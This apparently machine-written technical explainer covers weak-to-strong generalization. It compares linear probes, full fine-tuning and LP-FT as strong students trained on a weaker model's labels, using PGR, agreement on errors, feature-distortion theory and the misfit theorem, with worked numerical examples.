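# Linear probing versus full fine-tuning of strong students on weak labels

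## Two ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels, and how they are scored

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on labels from a less capable one, some of them wrong, and becomes more accurate than the model that produced them. The less capable model is the weak supervisor, its predictions are the weak labels, and the model that trains on them is the strong student. Much of the interest comes from AI safety, because people may one day have to train systems whose work they cannot fully check. Having a small model label data for a large one is an easy way to simulate that situation.

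In a simple example, a model receives a science question from the SciQ dataset and one of its several candidate answers, and must output 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A small language model learns this task from correct labels on half of the questions, then labels the other half and gets perhaps a third of them wrong. A much larger model then trains only on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. Its pretraining (the long first phase of training, on general text) included a great deal of text about science, so its internal activations probably contain most of the information needed to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The trainer wants the larger model to use that information rather than reproduce the small model's mistakes.

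The trainer can update all of the large model's weights on the weak labels (full fine-tuning), or freeze the model and train only a linear classifier on its internal representations (linear probing). A linear classifier is less able to fit the weak model's mistakes, but also less able to learn the right answers.

### The three-step experiment

The standard way to study this comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They first trained a small pretrained model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset, then used its predictions on the other half as the weak labels. They split the data because the supervisor could have memorised the answers in its own training half, and its labels there would then overstate its accuracy on new examples. For the same reason, they kept all pairs that share a question in the same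 half. The weak labels were "soft", meaning that the student was trained on the supervisor's probability for each answer and not just a 0 or a 1.

They then trained a larger model, the student, on the weak labels. They also trained a fresh copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do with good supervision. The accuracy of this copy is the strong ceiling. Outside the laboratory, the ceiling couldn't be measured because correct labels would be missing. On the text tasks, they also used weak labels to decide when to stop training the student, so correct labels didn't influence that decision.

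Burns and colleagues ran this experiment on 22 text-classification datasets, chess puzzles, and the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. They converted the text-classification datasets into balanced yes-or-no tasks, where guessing scores 50%. They used models from the GPT-4 family of 2023. Newer studies use the same design with different models. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) pairs a Qwen model of 1.8 billion weights with one of 14 billion.

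### Which weights move

A classifier built on a pretrained model has two parts. The large part turns an input into a list of numbers, its features, which are the activations at some layer of the model, usually the last. The small part, the head, takes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a prediction. In the notation of Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, the prediction for an input x is

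f(x) = vᵀ g_B(x)

where g_B(x) is the feature vector, B stands for all the weights that produce it, and v is the head. Pretraining leaves B at some value B₀.

In linear probing, B stays at B₀ and we train only v, in practice often by fitting a logistic regression to a fixed table of activations. Because the model is frozen, wrong labels can affect how labels line up with features but cannot change the features themselves, as *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) points out for image models.

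In full fine-tuning, gradient descent updates the head v and B together, with B starting from B₀. Many practitioners initialize the head at random, but Burns and colleagues copied the weights the language model uses to score "0" and "1" as possible next words, so that the head began with some relation to the task.

LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) first fits a probe, then fine-tunes all the weights, with the probe's v as the starting head. Kumar and colleagues recommend it because gradient descent changes the features less when the head already fits the data. Since all the weights still change, LP-FT places no hard limit on what the student can express. Burns and colleagues tried it on weak labels in 2023 and saw no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, though they describe those trials as preliminary.

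With 4,096 features and a yes-or-no task, a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, counting a constant term, while full fine-tuning of an eight-billion-weight model adjusts all eight billion weights. The word "fine-tuning" sometimes also covers methods in between. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models from 2024, fine-tuned its students with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low-rank update. Its probes read a middle layer of the student instead of the last one.

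### Learning the task or learning the supervisor

A student trained on weak labels can learn the task, which here is judging whether an answer is correct, or it can learn to predict what the supervisor would say about the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) drew this distinction before the experiment, for a model that answers people's questions about a situation it understands better than they do. The paper called the good outcome a "direct translator", which reports what the model has worked out, and the bad one a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude. If the people who label the training data never make mistakes, both fit the data equally well. If they do, the simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistakes.

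Training pushes the student's output towards the supervisor's output on every training example. With unlimited examples, any difference between the two adds to the loss, so the student with the lowest loss is an exact copy of the supervisor. Its accuracy is then the same as the supervisor's, and training has recovered none of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) derives the same result in a mathematical model of one network imitating another, where the error left after perfect imitation is exactly the teacher's own. EleutherAI points out that this is not overfitting in the usual sense of memorising individual examples, because the copy would also match the supervisor on new test questions.

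The argument has two premises, either of which can fail. One is that the student has unlimited data. Real students train on a limited set, often for only a pass or two, and *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) constructs linear cases in which the student can represent the supervisor completely and still converges on the right answers, even though the weak labels look almost random. Most current explanations of why students beat their supervisors depend on one of the premises failing. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater student capacity, heavier or different regularisation (penalties that keep the fit simple), and stopping training before the student has absorbed the errors.

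The other premise is that the student can copy the supervisor. A fully fine-tuned large model presumably can, or can come close, but a probe may not be able to. Even with unlimited weak labels, a probe learns only the best approximation to the supervisor that a weighted sum of fixed features allows, so it misses any of the supervisor's behaviour that such a sum can't express.

### The hypothesis

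The argument for freezing the features is that it leaves the student fewer ways to encode the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues raised a version of this argument, noting that if a probe could come close to the best solution, probing would greatly narrow the search for the behaviour the trainer wants.

A probe can still learn some of the small model's mistakes. Suppose the small model tends to mark long answers as correct. If the large model's features encode answer length linearly, a probe can pick up this bias as easily as a fine-tuned model can. But the probe will not learn mistakes that depend on a combination of wordings that no weighted sum of the features tracks. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) make this point precise for students that are linear in their labels, which include linear heads trained on frozen features with squared loss. Such a student fully inherits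 any error that the features can express and filters out the rest, regardless of the errors' size. The probe also cannot learn any part of the correct answer that the features do not express linearly, however good the labels are.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that methods which train few weights hold up better than full fine-tuning when 20% to 60% of labels are wrong, apparently because they have less capacity to memorise. It is unclear how far this applies to labels from a weak model. Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's mistakes depend on the input and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. A student can also learn a pattern in these mistakes without memorising individual labels.

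### Performance gap recovered, and its two ceilings

The usual score is performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three terms are normally accuracies on test questions with known answers. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. (EleutherAI puts a different measure into the same formula, the area under the ROC curve, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Burns and colleagues.)

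Probing and fine-tuning are hard to compare by performance gap recovered (PGR) because each method has its own ceiling, the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct labels. Suppose a supervisor is right 65% of the time. A probe trained on its labels reaches 70%, and the same kind of probe reaches 72% on correct labels, so the first probe has recovered 5 of 7 points, a PGR of 71%. A fine-tuned student reaches 74% against a ceiling of 82%, which is 9 of 17 points, a PGR of 53%. The probe has the higher PGR but the lower accuracy. The supervisor and student figures here are invented, but the ceilings are averages that Burns and colleagues measured for the two methods.

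Both numbers are correct. Wrong labels lowered the probe's accuracy by 2 points and the fine-tuned student's by 8, so in that sense the probe was less affected by them. But freezing the features lowered the probe's accuracy by 10 points even without wrong labels. Scoring both students against the higher ceiling would drop the probe's PGR to 29% and put the fine-tuned student ahead. With one supervisor and one ceiling, though, PGR is only accuracy on another scale and no longer isolates the damage from wrong labels.

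A low ceiling also makes the denominator of PGR small. If the supervisor in the example were right 71% of the time, each point of probe accuracy would move the probe's PGR by 100 percentage points. If it were right 74% of the time, a probe at 70% would get a PGR of 200% despite being worse than its supervisor. The code released with OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) avoids such results by leaving out every pair in which the supervisor matches or beats the ceiling. This is sensible for a study of fine-tuning alone, but in a comparison of the two methods it would tend to remove more probes than fine-tuned students, and the probes removed would be the least useful ones.

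A student could also, in principle, score above the ceiling. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over 180 training runs, in which fine-tuning on correct labels raised strong models' accuracy from 75.1% to 86.3%. The weak supervisor was right on some questions that the fine-tuned model got wrong, so a student that was right wherever either of them was right would have reached 89.2%.

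A high PGR can also fail to carry over to other models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested methods for training small models to predict which chat reply people prefer. Methods tuned by hand reached a PGR of at most 0.23, while teams of AI agents found methods that reached up to 0.97. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, on a production model, it gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

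### Agreement on errors

Accuracy and PGR don't show whether a student copies its supervisor, so Burns and colleagues also measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Goel and colleagues note that two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Agreement on errors is more informative. It is the share of the supervisor's wrong answers on the test for which the student gives the same wrong answer.

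The students from the example show why this needs its own measurement. The supervisor gets 650 of 1,000 test questions right and 350 wrong. Here are two invented ways the probe could reach 70% and the fine-tuned student 74%.

| Case and student | Right where the supervisor is right (of 650) | Right where the supervisor is wrong (of 350) | Accuracy | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, probe | 540 | 160 | 70% | 54% |
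| Case A, fine-tuned | 610 | 130 | 74% | 63% |
| Case B, probe | 620 | 80 | 70% | 77% |
| Case B, fine-tuned | 600 | 140 | 74% | 60% |

In case A, the probe repeats fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as the hypothesis predicts, but it is still less accurate because it also disagrees more often with the supervisor's correct labels. In case B, the probe repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes. Accuracy and PGR are the same in both cases.

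Agreement on errors can overstate copying, because some questions are hard for every model and a student can miss them without having copied the supervisor. This especially affects probes, since a less accurate student makes more mistakes of every kind, and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Training the same kind of student on correct labels helps show which mistakes it could have avoided. Goel and colleagues made this comparison for fine-tuning. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on correct labels got right, their weakly supervised students were right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's mistake about 28% of the time.

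A fair test of the hypothesis therefore needs to train a probe and a fine-tuned student on the same weak labels and compare their accuracy, PGR under each method's own ceiling, and agreement on errors. Burns and colleagues ran a separate set of experiments with probes as students, but the supervisors were also probes, so these students learned from different labels, with different mistakes, than the fine-tuned students did.

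## The theory that fine-tuning distorts pretrained features, and whether it applies to wrong labels

The best-developed argument for freezing a model's features comes from a comparison of linear probing and full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fully fine-tuned image models often do worse than linear probes on images unlike their training data, even though they usually do better on familiar ones. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes features more for inputs that resemble the training data than for other inputs, so a head that suits the changed features fits the others badly. Some of the mathematics requires correct labels, so only part of the theory applies when a weak model supplies the labels.

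### Which features fine-tuning changes

Kumar and colleagues analyse a very simple network, whose features are a linear function of the input. Its prediction is

f(x) = vᵀBx

where x is a list of d numbers, the matrix B turns it into k features (with k much smaller than d), and v is the head. Training minimises the squared loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

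Let rᵢ = vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ be the residual on training example i, meaning the prediction minus the label. The loss L is the sum of the squared residuals. The derivative of the prediction vᵀBxᵢ with respect to B is vxᵢᵀ, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂B = 2 Σᵢ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

and gradient flow moves B the opposite way. (The paper's main text prints the residual with its sign reversed, while the appendix has it right. The next step works with either sign.)

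Suppose a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, so that xᵢᵀu = 0 for all i. Multiplying the gradient by u gives zero, so Bu keeps its pretrained value B₀u throughout training. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only along directions in the span of the training inputs.

The head's gradient is 2 Σᵢ rᵢ Bxᵢ. Combining the two gradients shows that the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant during fine-tuning. The head therefore cannot grow unless the features grow too, and the features can grow only along the training directions. Both facts hold even when the labels are wrong, because labels enter the gradients only through the residuals.

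### The lower bound, and the case for LP-FT

Suppose the truth is y = v\*ᵀB\*x, and write w\* = B\*ᵀv\* for the correct weights on the input. Kumar and colleagues assume that the pretrained features B₀ lie within a distance ε of the ideal features B\*, that the training inputs leave more than k directions uncovered, and that the unfamiliar test inputs vary in every direction. Up to a constant factor, the error of fine-tuning on those inputs then satisfies

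√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

Here L_ood is the mean squared error on the unfamiliar inputs, and σ_min(Σ) measures how much those inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions the training data doesn't cover, so cos θ is zero if some feature lies entirely within the training directions. φ measures how bad the starting head v₀ is, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|. Poor features make ε large, so the bound then guarantees nothing.

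The proof uses the two facts about the gradients to show that fine-tuning makes errors whether or not the head gets close to v\*. The features never change along uncovered directions, so accurate predictions there need a head close to v\*. A random or zero head has to move a long way to get that close, and if it does, the features along the training directions must change too, which makes the predictions on those directions wrong.

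The bound holds throughout training, so early stopping does not remove the problem. Early stopping can help with ordinary overfitting because training passes through a good model before making it worse, but here the path from B₀ never passes through one.

LP-FT is meant to reduce φ by starting fine-tuning from the probe's head. With perfect features and training inputs that exercise all of them, the probe finds the correct head exactly. Every residual is then zero, so both gradients are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues call this a first-cut result, since with perfect features the probe alone is enough. They could not prove an upper bound on LP-FT's error for imperfect features.

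Their measurements on real networks fit this account only roughly. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. Familiar images' features moved more, as expected, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear model features outside the training directions do not move at all. LP-FT moved both kinds nearly 20 times less, which is stronger evidence that a poorly initialized head causes most of the change.

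### A two-axis example

An invented example with two input directions shows how this works. The true rule has weights w = (2, 2). Pretraining has left a single feature with weights b = (1, 1), so the truth is exactly twice the feature. The head v starts at 0, and every training input lies on the first axis: the input is (1, 0) and the correct label is 2. (Kumar and colleagues scale features to unit length. Leaving them at (1, 1) keeps the numbers simple.)

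The probe can change only v. It fits the label at v = 2, which gives weights of (2, 2), so its predictions are also correct along the second axis, which the training data did not cover.

Fine-tuning changes v and b₁, the feature's first weight. The second weight, b₂, stays at 1 because no training input has a second component. Training conserves v² − b₁², which starts at −1, so b₁² = 1 + v² throughout. Training ends when v·b₁ = 2, or v²(1 + v²) = 4, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The model's final weights, (v·b₁, v·b₂), are therefore about (2, 1.25). The first is correct, but the second is 0.75 too low because b₁ grew along with v, so v stopped at 1.25 instead of the 2 it would have reached with b₁ fixed at 1.

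Stopping early would not help. Throughout training the weights are (v√(1 + v²), v), so the second weight is correct only when v = 2, and by then the first would be 4.47 instead of 2. LP-FT starts from the probe's solution, where the loss is already zero, so it stays at (2, 2).

The amount of distortion depends on the scale of the features. If pretraining had left the feature at (10, 10), fine-tuning would end almost exactly at (2, 2), because a tiny head would be enough and the feature would barely move. At (0.1, 0.1), it would end near (2, 0.14). *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives exact formulas for the effect of initial scale in another simple model, a diagonal linear network, and finds four regimes that differ in how far the network reuses old features and learns new ones. Feature change is not harmful in itself. In the diagonal network, a smaller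 scale in the early layers helps on tasks that need only some of the pretrained features, because the network can refine them.

### The same example with a wrong label

If a weak supervisor labels the first axis 3 instead of 2, the probe fits this label with v = 3 and ends at (3, 3). For fine-tuning, the condition becomes v²(1 + v²) = 9, so v ≈ 1.59 and the weights end near (3, 1.59). The table also includes a supervisor that errs in the other direction. The correct weights are (2, 2) in every column.

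| Method | Label 2 (correct) | Label 3 (too high) | Label 1 (too low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |
| Full fine-tuning | (2, 1.25) | (3, 1.59) | (1, 0.79) |
| LP-FT | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, 1) |

All three methods fully reproduce the supervisor's error on the first axis. The probe extends more of that error to the second axis than fine-tuning does. Raising the label from 2 to 3 raises the probe's second weight by 1 but the fine-tuned model's by only 0.34. The probe's feature treats both axes alike, so the probe extends both correct and wrong labels to unseen inputs.

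Fine-tuning also ends closer to the truth on the second axis when the label is 3, but this is partly luck. Distortion lowers the second weight while the overstated label raises it, so the two errors partly cancel. When the label is too low, both errors lower the weight, and fine-tuning ends further from 2 than the probe does. Fine-tuning therefore passes on less of the supervisor's error but adds error from distortion.

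Early stopping also works differently when labels are wrong. The probe passes through the correct solution, (2, 2), on its way to (3, 3). Fine-tuning passes through (2, 1.25), which is correct only on the training axis. But knowing when to stop would require correct labels, and if the supervisor's label is too low, training never reaches the correct value.

### Good features, correct labels, unfamiliar inputs

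Feature distortion implies that a linear probe is the better student only if the pretrained features are good, the labels are correct and the test inputs are unfamiliar.

The theory assumes that the truth is close to a weighted sum of the pretrained features. Weak labels don't change those features, so the assumption is as plausible as it is with correct labels. It is a strong assumption, though, and the ten-point gap between the ceilings of probes and fine-tuned models in Burns and colleagues' 2023 experiments suggests that it fails on many language tasks. Whether it holds also varies between models. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares the two methods on models of brain recordings. Fine-tuning EEGPT gave worse results than a probe in 19 of 24 conditions, with an average loss of 5.1 points over all 24. Fine-tuning CBraMod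 gave better results than a probe in 19 of 25, with an average gain of 5.9 points. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to feature distortion but does not try LP-FT or any other remedy that would test the explanation.

Correct labels are missing by design. The lower bound for fine-tuning survives this, because its proof never uses the labels. What fails is the guarantee for the probe. With correct labels, Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe's error on unfamiliar inputs shrinks to nothing as the features approach perfection, while fine-tuning's does not. Suppose instead that the labels are the truth plus a list of errors e, one for each training example, and let Φ be the table of training features. Even with perfect features, least squares then gives

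v_probe = v\* + (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀe

The extra term disappears only if the label errors are uncorrelated with every feature. With many examples, this is nearly true of independent errors that average to zero, but it is not true of systematic errors that are correlated with the features, which is consistent with Li and Cai's result. So with a weak supervisor, the theory still guarantees that the fine-tuned model makes errors on some unfamiliar inputs, but it no longer guarantees that the probe does better.

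The premise about unfamiliar inputs also usually fails, at least in experiments. The standard experiment draws its test questions from the same dataset as the weak labels, and under the theory the probe has no advantage there unless the training set is too small to cover all the familiar directions. Kumar and colleagues prove that, on familiar inputs, fine-tuning reaches zero error and the probe does not if the features are imperfect.

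That proof also needs correct labels, and without them its reasoning favours the probe. Fine-tuning reaches zero error because it can fit any linear labelling of the training inputs, including a wrong one. Suppose the training data in the example cover both axes equally and the correct label for each axis is 2, but the supervisor labels the first axis 3. Fine-tuning ends at (3, 2), reproducing the mistake exactly. The probe has to give both axes the same weight, so it ends at (2.5, 2.5). Its squared error, added over the two axes, is 0.5, against 1 for fine-tuning. The probe does better here because it cannot fit the supervisor's labels, and feature distortion plays no part.

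The bound also depends on the head's starting weights, and is strongest when they are random or zero. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, the head starts from the language model's output weights. If these already point in roughly the right direction, φ is smaller and there is less distortion for a probe to avoid.

### LP-FT when the probe cannot fit the labels

In the last example, LP-FT moves the feature less than ordinary fine-tuning does but copies the error just as completely. Starting from the probe's (2.5, 2.5), it moves the feature by a distance of 0.28, against 0.84 for fine-tuning from a zero head, and both methods end at the same wrong answer, (3, 2). This weakens the case for LP-FT as a compromise for weak labels, which assumes that moving the features less means copying fewer errors.

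The reason becomes clearer in work on real language models. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, approximate fine-tuning by a single pass over the data in which the network's outputs respond linearly to small changes in its weights. The change in the features of an input x is then

η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

where η is the learning rate, Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly training on example i moves the features of x, V₀ is the head at the start, and δᵢ is the label minus the predicted probability. For the linear model, this reproduces Kumar and colleagues' result that features outside the training directions stay put.

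Probing first reduces feature change by making most of the δᵢ smaller, as Kumar and colleagues had argued, and by making the head much larger. V₀ appears once in the formula for the features but twice in the formula for the outputs, so when the head is large, a small change in the features produces a large change in the prediction. In experiments with RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, probing raised the norm of the head from about 1 to 25 on one dataset and 31 on another, while ordinary fine-tuning left it near 1. Scaling the head up by hand also reduced feature change in almost every case.

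Tomihari and Sato used the datasets' ordinary labels, but their formula implies a problem with weak ones. After a probe has trained on weak labels, the δᵢ that remain large belong mostly to examples where the probe disagrees with the supervisor. Some of these labels are correct but the probe could not fit them, and others are mistakes that it filtered out. Fine-tuning then pushes the student towards the supervisor's label in both cases, and because the head is 25 times larger, the features need not change much for the student to match it. This may partly explain why LP-FT brought no improvement in Burns and colleagues' preliminary trials. LoRA probably has the same problem, since Tomihari and Sato show that, under the same approximation and with linear features, it acts like full fine-tuning with the effect of feature changes multiplied by a constant.

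A trainer can control how much the features change by varying the length of the probing stage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, in a two-layer linear model, more probing steadily reduces the distance the features later move. Too much probing can leave the classes overlapping because the features hardly adapt. With weak labels, adaptation also carries a risk, because the same movement that separates the true classes can also separate out the examples the supervisor mislabeled.

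Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study the case where pretraining has missed a feature. Their network has one layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The target function is a sum of m + 1 such units, and pretraining has found m of them. In an experiment with m = 20, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 correctly labelled examples, the probe's test loss stayed above a floor because it could not represent the missing unit. LP-FT did well for the first few passes over the data, then deteriorated, and distorted the features about as much as full fine-tuning did. The probe had compensated for the missing feature by giving the 20 good ones the wrong weights, and fine-tuning moved the features as it corrected those weights. This suggests that when the features are incomplete, LP-FT delays distortion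 but does not prevent it.

Two other methods did better. One trains the head much faster than the features, and the other penalises the hidden weights for moving away from their pretrained values. Both learned the new feature and kept the old ones nearly intact. For an idealised version of the method with the fast head, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the input dimension, however many features pretraining has already supplied. (The proof requires the input dimension to be large compared with m².)

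Learning the missing unit helps only if that unit is part of the truth, which the theorem does not require. Suppose instead that the truth is the sum of the m pretrained units, and the extra unit is a systematic error that the supervisor adds to its labels. The mathematics is unchanged, so the method with the fast head learns the supervisor's error from the same modest number of examples, without distorting any pretrained features. A probe cannot learn the extra unit, though it can imitate part of it by shifting its weights on the others. With 20 orthogonal features, Boursier and Flammarion's formulas imply that the probe would absorb about 29% of the error, measured by its mean square, and filter out the rest. Protecting the pretrained features therefore does not make a student resist the supervisor's errors. Of the methods in this experiment, only the probe resists them, because it cannot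 fully fit the labels.

### Simple cues

Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, give another reason to prefer a probe, which may be more relevant to weak labels than distortion is. Neural networks tend to rely on a simple cue when one predicts the labels, even if more complex information would work better on new data. To measure this, Trivedi and colleagues joined photographs of ten kinds of object to handwritten digits. They assigned each kind a digit (2 for birds, for instance), and the photograph appeared with its assigned digit in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training examples. The label was always the kind of object in the photograph.

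They then tested the models on photographs from a different dataset, once with matching digits and once with random digits. A model that relies on the digit loses accuracy when the digits are random.

| Digits matching in training | Method | Accuracy, matching digits | Accuracy, random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Linear probe | 91.6% | 79.1% |
| 95% | Full fine-tuning | 98.1% | 60.2% |
| 95% | LP-FT | 97.9% | 84.2% |
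| 99% | Linear probe | 93.9% | 78.6% |
| 99% | Full fine-tuning | 99.3% | 36.3% |
| 99% | LP-FT | 94.8% | 78.1% |
| 100% | Linear probe | 95.1% | 77.0% |
| 100% | Full fine-tuning | 97.9% | 27.0% |
| 100% | LP-FT | 95.9% | 75.5% |

Fine-tuning lost 38 to 71 points when the digits became random, while the probe lost 12 to 18. The pretrained features already represented the photographs well, and fine-tuning largely replaced them with features that represented the digit.

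A small model is likely to make mistakes of this kind, such as marking long answers as correct. A student that easily learns simple cues would then learn the supervisor's mistakes too. The experiment does not test this directly, because all its labels were correct, so a student that relied on the photograph could always fit them. If a supervisor had labelled by the digit, the digit would have fitted the labels better than the photograph, and that would have pulled the probe towards the digit too. The probe lost 12 to 18 points, which shows that its features already let a linear classifier use the digit.

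LP-FT had the best accuracy on random digits when 5% of the training examples broke the pattern, so some feature change can help if the training data contain evidence against the cue. Trivedi and colleagues also found that tasks differ in how much feature change they need. On CIFAR-10 photographs without digits, fine-tuning changed the features most and reached 95.4%, against 94.4% for LP-FT and 91.4% for the probe. They warn that LP-FT depends heavily on its first stage. If the probe reaches a low loss by using a simple cue, little gradient remains for the fine-tuning stage to learn anything more complex. A cue the probe learned from a weak supervisor would probably survive for the same reason, just as the wrong label of 3 did in the two-axis example.

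## Theory of students with frozen features: which errors a probe can and cannot copy

A probe filters out a supervisor's error only where no weighted sum of the probe's features can reproduce that error. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that, for squared loss and under two conditions, a student improves on its supervisor by at least the student's misfit, the disagreement with the weak labels that remains after training.

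### The misfit theorem

Let T(x) be the correct answer for input x, W(x) the supervisor's label and S(x) the student's prediction, all real numbers. Let D(a, b) be the average squared difference between a and b over all inputs. The supervisor's error is D(W, T), the student's error is D(S, T), and the misfit is D(S, W).

Training selects S from some class of functions. With unlimited weak labels, S is the member of the class closest to W. If the class is convex and contains T, then

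D(S, T) ≤ D(W, T) − D(S, W)

A class is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor, so the supervisor's errors can be systematic, such as always favoring long answers.

The proof treats training as a projection of W onto the class:

1. S and T both belong to the class, so by convexity S + t(T − S) belongs to it too, for any t between 0 and 1.
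2. No member is closer to W than S is, so moving from S towards T cannot reduce the distance to W. Expanding the square, with E for the average over inputs, gives t² E[(T − S)²] + 2t E[(T − S)(S − W)] ≥ 0.
3. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves E[(T − S)(S − W)] ≥ 0.
4. Since T − W = (T − S) + (S − W), squaring and averaging gives D(W, T) = D(S, T) + D(S, W) + 2E[(T − S)(S − W)]. The last term is not negative, which proves the inequality.

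S, T and W form a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees at S, so the side from W to T is the longest.

Linear heads on frozen features form a convex class, because averaging two heads v and v′ gives another head, (v + v′)/2. With linear heads, t can also be negative, which forces the term in step 3 to be zero. The gain then equals the misfit instead of being at least as large. In simulations by Charikar and colleagues with 100 artificial tasks, an eight-layer student and a two-layer supervisor, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly.

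### Why full fine-tuning falls outside the theorem

Two fine-tuned networks usually have different features, and a single network of the same size usually cannot compute the average of their outputs. For example, a single ReLU unit can compute max(0, x) or max(0, −x), but not their average, |x|/2.

If the set of functions the student can learn is not convex, the one closest to the supervisor can be further from the truth than the supervisor is. Suppose the correct answer is always 0, the supervisor always outputs 1, and the student can output only 0 or 1.9. Training picks 1.9 because its squared distance from the supervisor's output is 0.81, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The student's squared error is then 3.61, and the supervisor's is 1. Charikar and colleagues also tried some non-convex classes and found roughly the same relation between gain and misfit, so such extreme failures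 may be rare.

A large model can probably reproduce the supervisor. With unlimited data, its misfit is then zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain, so any improvement has to come from another source, such as changes in the features during training.

### One supervisor and four students

How much of the supervisor's error a probe copies depends heavily on which features are frozen, as an invented example shows. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1. The true label is x₁ and the supervisor's label is 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂, so the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. To get accuracies as well, suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the sign of the output answers a yes-or-no question. The supervisor is then right 79.5% of the time.

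| Student | Function it learns | Misfit | Squared error | Accuracy | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on x₁ | 0.8x₁ | 0.36 | 0.04 | 100% | 0% |
| Student able to fit everything | 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0 | 0.40 | 79.5% | 100% |
| Probe on the single feature 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ | 0 | 0.40 | 79.5% | 100% |
| Probe on x₂ | 0.6x₂ | 0.64 | 1.36 | 50% | 100% |

The probe on x₁ cannot express the supervisor's use of x₂, so it drops that error. It copies the supervisor's other error, a weight of 0.8 on x₁ instead of the correct 1, but this never changes the sign of the answer. The probe's gain of 0.36 equals its misfit, consistent with the theorem.

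The probe on 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ has only one adjustable weight, yet it copies the supervisor perfectly. Having few parameters therefore does not prevent a probe from copying the supervisor's errors if its features align with them.

The probe on x₂ has the largest misfit and the worst results. Its overall accuracy is no better than chance, yet it repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes, because the supervisor is wrong only when x₂ has the opposite sign to x₁ and outweighs it. A large misfit is therefore encouraging only if the features can represent the true labels.

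### When the features miss part of the truth

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for features that cannot fully represent the true task and for a limited number of weak labels. If the best head has error ε on the true task and the student is trained on n weak labels, the inequality holds up to extra terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4). The √ε term can be substantial, since an ε of 0.01 adds 0.1 times a constant.

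For linear heads and unlimited weak labels, the same geometry gives an exact answer. Any function of the input splits into a part that a weighted sum of the features can express and a remainder that is orthogonal to all such sums. Measuring each part by its mean square gives

student error = expressible part of the supervisor's error + inexpressible part of the truth

supervisor error = expressible part of its error + inexpressible part of its error

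The probe copies all of the supervisor's error that its features can express, as Li and Cai's result implies. It therefore beats its supervisor exactly when its features miss less of the truth than of the supervisor's error. For the probe on x₂, the supervisor's error is 0.40, of which the features can express 0.36 and miss 0.04. The features also miss all of the truth, which has size 1, so the student's error is 1 + 0.36 = 1.36.

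The inexpressible part of the truth is the error of the probe's strong ceiling, so it remains even if every weak label is correct.

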